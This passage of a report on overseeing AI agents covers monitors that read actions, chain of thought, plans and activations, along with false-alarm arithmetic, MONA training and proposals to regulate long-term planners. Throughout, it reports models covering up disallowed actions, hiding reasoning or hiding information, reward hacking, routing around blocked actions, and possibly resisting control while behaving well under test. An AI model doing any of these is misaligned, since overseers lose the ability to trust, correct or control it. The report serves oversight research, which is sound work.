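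Stronger models have related problems. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude and other AI systems have sometimes tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. That is more serious than an overstated report, which Xu and colleagues don't treat as evidence of intent to deceive.

A monitor may still be able to find a problem when the agent's report is false. For example, if a file is missing, the error message is still in the result of the tool call, provided that the harness keeps the full record instead of replacing it with the agent's own summary.

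### Monitors that read reasoning and activations

Tool calls record what an agent did, and its chain of thought often explains why. OpenAI found in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* that monitors with access only to actions and outputs did far worse than monitors that read the chain of thought. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Monitoring worked fairly well, though not perfectly, on most of the frontier reasoning models in the study.

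Newer models may be harder to monitor this way. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Training can also make monitoring harder if developers reward a model for how its reasoning reads, because the model may learn to leave out what an overseer would want to see.

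OpenAI therefore combines several methods to monitor its internal agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model that acts as a reviewer, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation, after which people respond. This order probably saves compute, since a probe takes little enough to run on everything and an investigation takes too much. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic.

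Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards research that could help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. One of its aims is to catch misaligned behaviour that a model never puts into words. Lindsey argues that if written reasoning reveals less, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. A probe like the one in MCAIR would meet only part of this need, because it checks for only one thing, chosen in advance.

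Companies' own tests may also miss weaknesses in their monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that a staff member of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks in March 2026 testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to have this kind of access continuously, partly because models and monitors change quickly.

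### When a written plan is evidence of the plan acted on

A written plan is most trustworthy when software carries it out directly. In Otani and colleagues' full-plan agents, the harness runs the listed tool calls in order, so an overseer can tell without an experiment that the text determines what happens until a call fails.

A task list in a coding agent's context has a weaker link to its actions, because the model can depart from the list at any step. Developers could measure how strong that link is by editing the list partway through a run. In the shop example, they could swap two harmless steps, such as checking the payment logs and reading the retry function, and see whether the agent swaps them too. If it kept to the old order, the list would be a poor guide to what it does next. Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test when they reordered a plan, and Devstral-small would have failed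 it.

Chain of thought is better evidence when the model needs the text to solve the task, as it did on parity problems. An agent that has to combine the results of ten tool calls to choose its next step may have no settled choice until it has written its reasoning. The text is less trustworthy for simple choices, such as whether to call a tool, which the model may make before it starts writing its reasoning.

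It also matters whether a model could easily write misleading reasoning if it had a motive to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treats current models' difficulty with this as reassuring for safety. But a model could still leave something out even if it can't shape the rest of its reasoning at will. Task lists and final reports deserve more suspicion than chain of thought, because the agent writes them for a reader and developers often train it to make them look good.

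Any plan can also go out of date. If the agent in the shop example finds that the fault is in another company's payment service, its old list may stay in the context for an hour while it works on something else. The time of the last update can suggest that a plan is out of date, as can a run of tool calls that fit none of the listed steps.

When the agent adds "delete the duplicate charges from the customer database" to its list, an overseer has good reason to step in, even though the agent might never reach that step. The original five-item list contained no harmful step, but it gave much less assurance that the agent would do no harm, because "fix the code" could cover many actions, including a change to the database.

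## Which horizon a monitor should read

A monitor that reads the shop agent's task list can flag the agent's intention to delete charges from the customer database. It could instead read the next tool call, the agent's current subgoal, any plan stored in its activations, or its lasting goal, an aim that stays the same while plans change. The shop agent's lasting goal might be to fix the fault within the developer's limits or to make the accounts look right by any means, and either goal could produce the same commands for two hours.

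| What the monitor reads | Warning time | Stability | Readability | Influence on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | One step | Changes every step | High, because the tool call is text | Direct |
| Current subgoal | Until the subtask ends | Lasts until the agent finishes or drops it | Fair if the agent states it, poor otherwise | Strong where steering has confirmed it |
| Internal long-horizon plan | Up to 50 moves in Sokoban, unknown in software agents | Varies with the agent and task | Good in some games, poor elsewhere | Needs testing, and later layers can override it |
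| Written plan | The whole task | The text lasts, but can go out of date | High | Strong if software runs it, uncertain otherwise |
| Lasting goal | Potentially before any harmful plan exists | Highest | Lowest | Strong but indirect |

The next action gives the least warning, but the agent is certainly about to take it. A subgoal gives more warning and less detail. Klissarov and colleagues see skills as a possible interface for human correction, but also note that abstractions can obscure important details. For example, the subgoal "Clean up the payment records" could mean flagging the duplicate charges in a report or deleting them.

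A lasting goal would be the most valuable thing for a monitor to read, but it is also the hardest. The closest result so far is a probe that located the goal square on a grid, which is a location rather than an aim an agent might hide. A model's written reasoning is sometimes a better source. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when models pretend to have goals people would approve of, their reasoning text often reveals it.

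### How much warning is useful

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) marks three points in each unsafe run: the step where the risk first becomes visible, the step that breaks a rule, and the last step at which someone could still prevent the harm. The useful warning time runs from the first point to the third. Reading a plan can make the risk visible sooner, but the last chance to prevent the harm stays at the same step.

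Gu and colleagues train their monitor to respond differently as a run progresses. Before any risk is visible, the monitor earns a point for letting the agent continue and loses one for interrupting. Once a risk is visible but no violation has occurred, asking a question earns 1 point and stopping the agent earns 0.5. At the last preventable step, only stopping the agent earns points. In one of their examples, an agent handles personal data for a report it has permission to write, so a monitor that raised the alarm at the start would block legitimate work.

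Alarms can also come early by mistake. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on simulated coding runs, half of which contained a violation such as stealing data. A monitor with 847 text-matching rules flagged 86% of the bad runs but also 78% of the harmless ones. In the bad runs, its alarms came five steps before the violation on average, because harmless code had matched a rule. A language-model judge flagged 95% of the bad runs and 6% of the harmless ones, and 89% of its detections came at the violation or within three steps after it.

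Felicia and colleagues give no credit for an alarm raised before the agent's first bad step. That is reasonable for a monitor that reads only the steps so far, but a monitor that correctly read a harmful plan would raise its alarm before the first bad step, and this measure would wrongly count that alarm as a failure. A fair test of plan monitors would need to record both when the plan formed and when the agent acted on it.

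Even a justified early intervention can fail. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had supervisor models watch an agent do office work for a simulated online retailer. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it, but it could make only one replacement per run. The researchers then ran the agent five times from that point and compared its success rate with the rate when it repeated its original action.

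One supervisor, GPT-6.1 Sol, raised the success rate by 45.2 percentage points when it diagnosed finished failures, but by only 30.6 points when it watched the same 62 runs live. In the live runs it tended to step in early, and 81% of its interventions made the agent look something up instead of correcting the pending action. The agent could read the right document and still repeat its mistake later. Only one of the four models compared showed a clear gap between diagnosing finished failures and supervising live.

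Intervening as late as possible was no better. When Canale and Soulis had GPT-6.1 Sol correct only the last step of each finished run, its gain fell by 17.1 points. An overseer who acts on an early warning should therefore probably check the agent again closer to the dangerous step.

### Why read the long-horizon plan

Some actions are harmless or disastrous depending on what the agent does next. Suppose the shop agent cancels the contract with the shop's payment company at step 20 because it plans to sign up with another company at step 30. If the new company doesn't operate in the shop's country, the shop won't be able to take payments. The cancellation looks routine, and nothing in the first 19 steps shows that the replacement will fail. A monitor that read the plan could catch the problem before the cancellation.

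Steps that are safe on their own can be harmful in combination. A robot may pick up a knife or touch a person's arm, but it shouldn't touch the arm while holding the knife. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks for such combinations before a robot moves. The system splits an instruction into subtasks and judges each in the context of the whole instruction. If several acceptable subtasks would be dangerous together, it removes the fewest subtasks needed to break the combination. It also checks whether the final state would be safe and tests the complete plan against every relevant rule.

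On 97 long instructions that mixed safe and unsafe requests, the system blocked every unsafe request, and the robot completed the safe part in 83.5% of cases. The component that judges plans never receives the planner's explanation of why a plan is safe, so a persuasive explanation can't get a dangerous plan approved. Dantas and colleagues rank enforcing safety over whole plans, instead of single actions, among the field's most important open problems.

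This evidence supports checking a written plan that software will carry out in a small world where the system can simulate each step. It doesn't show that anyone could read such a plan from a language model's activations. A monitor that keeps a record of earlier steps could also catch many dangerous combinations without knowing the plan. For example, when the robot reaches for someone's arm, the record already shows that it is holding a knife. The monitor needs the plan only when the last chance to intervene safely comes before the record shows the danger, as with the cancelled contract.

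### Why the plan may be the wrong thing to read

An agent may have no long-horizon plan for a monitor to find. On the parity task, a model's answer became readable only when the model had counted the last digit. Aghzal and colleagues add that an agent may commit to a strategy gradually, and that this commitment may be spread over many internal features and not be clear at any single step.

In one study, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to choose actions from a list of those available on a web page. In 32.6% of 2,071 cases, it invented an action that wasn't on the list. Often it had settled on a strategy that didn't suit the site, such as typing a car's name into a search box that didn't exist. The researchers strengthened some attention heads and weakened some MLP layers. The best combination corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones, so a few components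 alone were probably not responsible for the strategy.

If the agent has no plan yet, the monitor can check again later, as long as the overseer doesn't treat the empty reading as evidence of safety. A monitor that reported "no settled plan" separately from "harmless plan" would help, but it would be hard to build because a plan the probe can't read looks the same as no plan.

A monitor may also be able to read a plan that the agent doesn't use. Researchers can check for this with an intervention, as they did with the Sokoban network, but they would have to repeat the test after any further training.

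The chess results are harder to answer, because the winning line did influence the network's output but the network still played another move. An alarm about an overridden plan may still be useful, because a developer would want to know if an agent repeatedly forms harmful plans and drops them at the last moment.

The simplest problem, and perhaps the most common, is that the agent changes its plan. How much this matters depends on how long plans last and how rare harmful plans are.

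### How many alarms would be right

Suppose that at each step a plan has a 0.97 chance of surviving, whatever has happened before. Its chance of lasting $n$ steps is then

$$0.97^n$$

which is 0.74 for 10 steps and 0.22 for 50. These numbers are only an illustration. Plans in Sokoban seem to last much better, since a probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead on hard levels. The chance of a change also varies during a task, and that network revised its plans mostly near the start.

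Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 95% of harmful plans and 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 plans, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful plans and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged plans, or about 9%, would be harmful.

The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how common harmful plans are. Felicia and colleagues calculate that about 60% of their language-model judge's alarms would be true if 8.1% of runs contained a violation. If only one run in 1,000 did, less than 2% of the alarms would be true.

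We can combine the two calculations if harmful plans last as long as harmless ones and the monitor is no better at detecting the ones that will last. When the harmful step is 50 steps away, the agent will still be following the original plan by then in about 21 of the 95 true alarms, or 2% of all alarms. When it is 10 steps away, the figure is 70 of the 95, or about 6% of all alarms.

These figures make early monitoring look almost useless, but they treat every abandoned plan as a danger that has passed. An agent that wants the duplicate charges gone might drop its plan to delete them from the database and decide to overwrite the database with an edited copy. Suppose that 80% of the plans that replace a harmful plan serve the same harmful goal and would reach the harm at about the same time. The danger then disappears in only 0.6% of steps (20% of 3%), so its chance of lasting 50 steps is

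$$0.994^{50} \approx 0.74$$

| Out of 1,094 alarms | Harm 10 steps away | Harm 50 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| The plan was harmful when the monitor read it | 95 | 95 |
| The agent still follows that plan at the harmful step | 70 | 21 |
| The agent still threatens the same harm, by any route | 89 | 70 |

At 50 steps, the agent still threatens the harm in 70 cases, but in 49 of them it has found another route. An overseer who responded to the alarm by blocking only the planned deletion would miss those 49. In a real example from Dantas and colleagues' review, agents found other unsafe routes after a monitor blocked their actions. A long-horizon plan may therefore poorly predict which harmful step the agent will take but still give good reason to investigate the agent's goal.

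The 999 false alarms remain, but they matter less if responding to them does little harm. In Canale and Soulis's experiment, unnecessary interventions hardly affected runs that were going to succeed, though in other settings they could stop urgent work. A developer could also send every alarm to a second monitor. If that monitor were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first monitor's, it would confirm about 90 of the true alarms and 10 of the false ones, so about 90% of the confirmed alarms would be true. Real monitors often make similar mistakes, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

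### Checking an agent when its subgoal changes

Reading the plan only once, early in the task, would miss later changes, but reading it at every step produces more false alarms. If each reading has a 1% false-alarm rate and errors are independent, 50 readings would cause at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless tasks, compared with about 5% for five readings. Repeated readings of the same plan probably share errors, so 40% is likely too high, but most of those readings would also add little information.

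A monitor could instead read the plan whenever the agent changes its subgoal. This is an inference from the cases above, not the researchers' own proposal. The agent decides what to do for the next several steps when an option ends or the metacontroller's switching gate opens. Checking at those moments would take far fewer readings than checking every step, and would reveal a new subgoal soon after the agent adopts it.

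Some coding systems already do something similar at the boundaries between declared phases of work. The harness in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) stops an agent from finishing a phase until certain conditions hold. For example, if files have been written at the agent's request, a security scan must find no problems. If three automatic repairs fail, the harness passes the problem to a person. In *Waypoint* (2026), a person approves the written plan, and the agent must then attach evidence, such as the output of a successful command, to each condition it checks.

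These checks cover the phases a developer has named, but an agent can change its aim within a phase, and approved plans also change. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a system in which a person approves the plan before the work starts, with no rule for changing the task file during a round of work. The agents added numbered amendments anyway, and the researchers approved them. A check that runs when the plan changes would catch more than a check tied to named phases.

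Sun and colleagues have their agent review its own work after it materially changes what it is doing. The agent must also review its results after ten tool calls or five minutes of work, even if nothing seems to have changed. A subgoal monitor would need a similar backup. If it detected 90% of changes and a task had three, it would detect all three only 73% of the time.

The best interval for the backup probably depends on how the agent is doing. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on 300 software faults, then ran it again with a monitor that gave advice at fixed intervals. Of the 155 faults the agent had failed to fix alone, it fixed 23.9% with advice every three steps and 14.2% with advice every 15. On the faults it had already fixed, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval. Some of the new successes may be luck, because an agent that fails once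 can succeed on a second try without help.

Wang and colleagues therefore built a monitor that waits longer after each inspection that finds no serious problem, up to a limit, and returns to frequent inspections after it replaces an action. With this monitor, the agent fixed 76 more faults than it did without one. These were ordinary mistakes, so the result doesn't show that the schedule would work on an agent that behaved well until inspections became less frequent.

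A plan is also harder to read reliably when the subgoal has just changed. The Sokoban network sometimes pushed a box before it had finished planning, and the simulated ant's first steps were often consistent with two destinations. The monitor should probably read the plan again a few steps later and delay any irreversible action until the reading is stable. Irreversible actions would still need checks at other times, because an agent can cause harm without changing its subgoal.

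The checks would have to be mostly automatic. In the interviews reported in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers rarely watched their agents in real time, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. They usually reviewed the finished work, which is too late to prevent an irreversible mistake.

### Training agents for short horizons

Instead of trying to read long plans, a developer could train the agent so that it gains nothing from plans its overseer wouldn't approve. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to do this. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits the action only with

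$$r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The estimate must not depend on what happens afterwards.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task, then a program that had to pass them. It earned rewards for correct tests and for a program that passed. Suppose, for example, that thorough tests earn 0.9 and lead to a program that earns 0.5, while easy tests earn 0.8 and lead to a program that earns 1.0. Ordinary training favours the easy tests because their total reward is 1.8, against 1.4 for the thorough ones. MONA favours the thorough tests because it trains the test-writing step only on the reward for the tests themselves, which is 0.9 for thorough tests and 0.8 for easy ones.

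In the real experiment, too, the model with ordinary training learned to write easy tests, earned high rewards and did badly on the researchers' own tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. In a simple grid world, an agent with a long training horizon learned to block a camera with one box to collect a reward twice, but the MONA agent did not.

MONA limits only how far ahead rewards count in training, so the agent can still carry out a long plan if the overseer approves of each step. Its main advantage over a monitor is that it doesn't require detecting the bad strategy. But it can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that memorises the test answers. The agent will also miss good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intend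 it for much more capable ones. Their language-model experiments had only two steps, so they are weak evidence about tasks with hundreds.

The rule against using outcomes is also easy to break. The cheating returned when the researchers estimated an action's usefulness by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result. To follow the rule, a company would have to give up some of what its agents could learn from real results.

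### Restricting long-term planners by law

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should not build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and propose strict controls on the resources needed to build them. The Center for AI Policy, which interviewed Cohen, cites the paper's definition of such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time. Cohen's main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning with a long horizon.

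If people can withhold an agent's reward, an agent that maximises reward over a long period has a reason to stop them, and a sufficiently capable one might succeed. Testing can't settle whether it would try, because giving it a real chance to escape control would be too dangerous, and an agent that recognised a fake chance would behave well until its release. Monitoring could have the same problem if the agent knew it was being monitored.

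Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be safe and extremely useful, and that a ban would prohibit some of them. He would relax the law once researchers could show which agents are safe. As a safer design, he suggests an agent that works inside a sealed room and maximizes only the rewards it receives before the door opens. He admits this would be inconvenient for many commercial uses.

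A low capability threshold would ban ordinary products, since coding agents already pursue goals over hundreds of actions, while a high one might take effect too late. The definition would also be hard to apply to a model that learned long-term planning in training without anyone designing it to. *Position* (2025) would base regulation on the sequences of actions that agents take autonomously, which a regulator could observe without first deciding whether the agent has an internal plan.

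People who favour monitoring and people who favour a ban disagree mainly about whether activation probes, reasoning text and realistic tests could together show that an agent won't resist control. If they could, a ban would give up a lot for little benefit. If a capable agent could defeat all three, good monitoring results would give false confidence.

### Keeping written reasoning readable

Korbak and colleagues want developers to protect an existing source of evidence, the reasoning that models write out. In a transformer, information can't pass from a later layer back to an earlier one except through the tokens the model writes. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore go through the text. If the most dangerous actions require such chains, the model has to write some of its planning where a monitor can read it. Models also often write out reasoning they don't strictly need,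 but developers can't rely on this tendency.

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well monitors can use a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to monitor during training. Korbak and colleagues don't want developers to commit unconditionally to keeping reasoning easy to monitor, because training the reasoning directly might sometimes make a model much safer.

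The argument has weakened as models have learned to do more without writing out their reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) acknowledges that this casts doubt on the future of reasoning monitors, but reports that developers can train models to write more informative reasoning. It does not establish whether the improvement would last through further training or an agent's attempts to evade the monitor. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that developers would also need to show that a model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning.

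Readable reasoning is the most practical of these approaches for today's agents, because a monitor can follow each revision of the plan without a new probe for every kind of task. But developers can damage it by using the monitor in training.

If a developer penalises everything a monitor flags, the agent can earn more reward either by stopping the bad behaviour or by continuing it in a form the monitor misses. Suppose 100 runs contain bad behaviour and the monitor flags 95. If training removed the behaviour found in those 95 runs and left the behaviour in the other five, there would be much less bad behaviour, but the monitor would detect none of what remained. The absence of flags would then be weak evidence of safety. This could happen with a probe or with a monitor of written plans.

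One of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments shows why it can be hard to establish what causes a model to hide information. A model had to summarise loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide it in the tone of the summary. The penalty may have had little to do with this, because the model also hid nationality in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of it. They suspect that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality.

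Developers can reduce the risk by keeping at least one monitor out of training and using it only to check the results. Some pressure remains, however. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers who use a monitor's findings to repair their training environments may gradually favour models whose bad behaviour the monitor misses.
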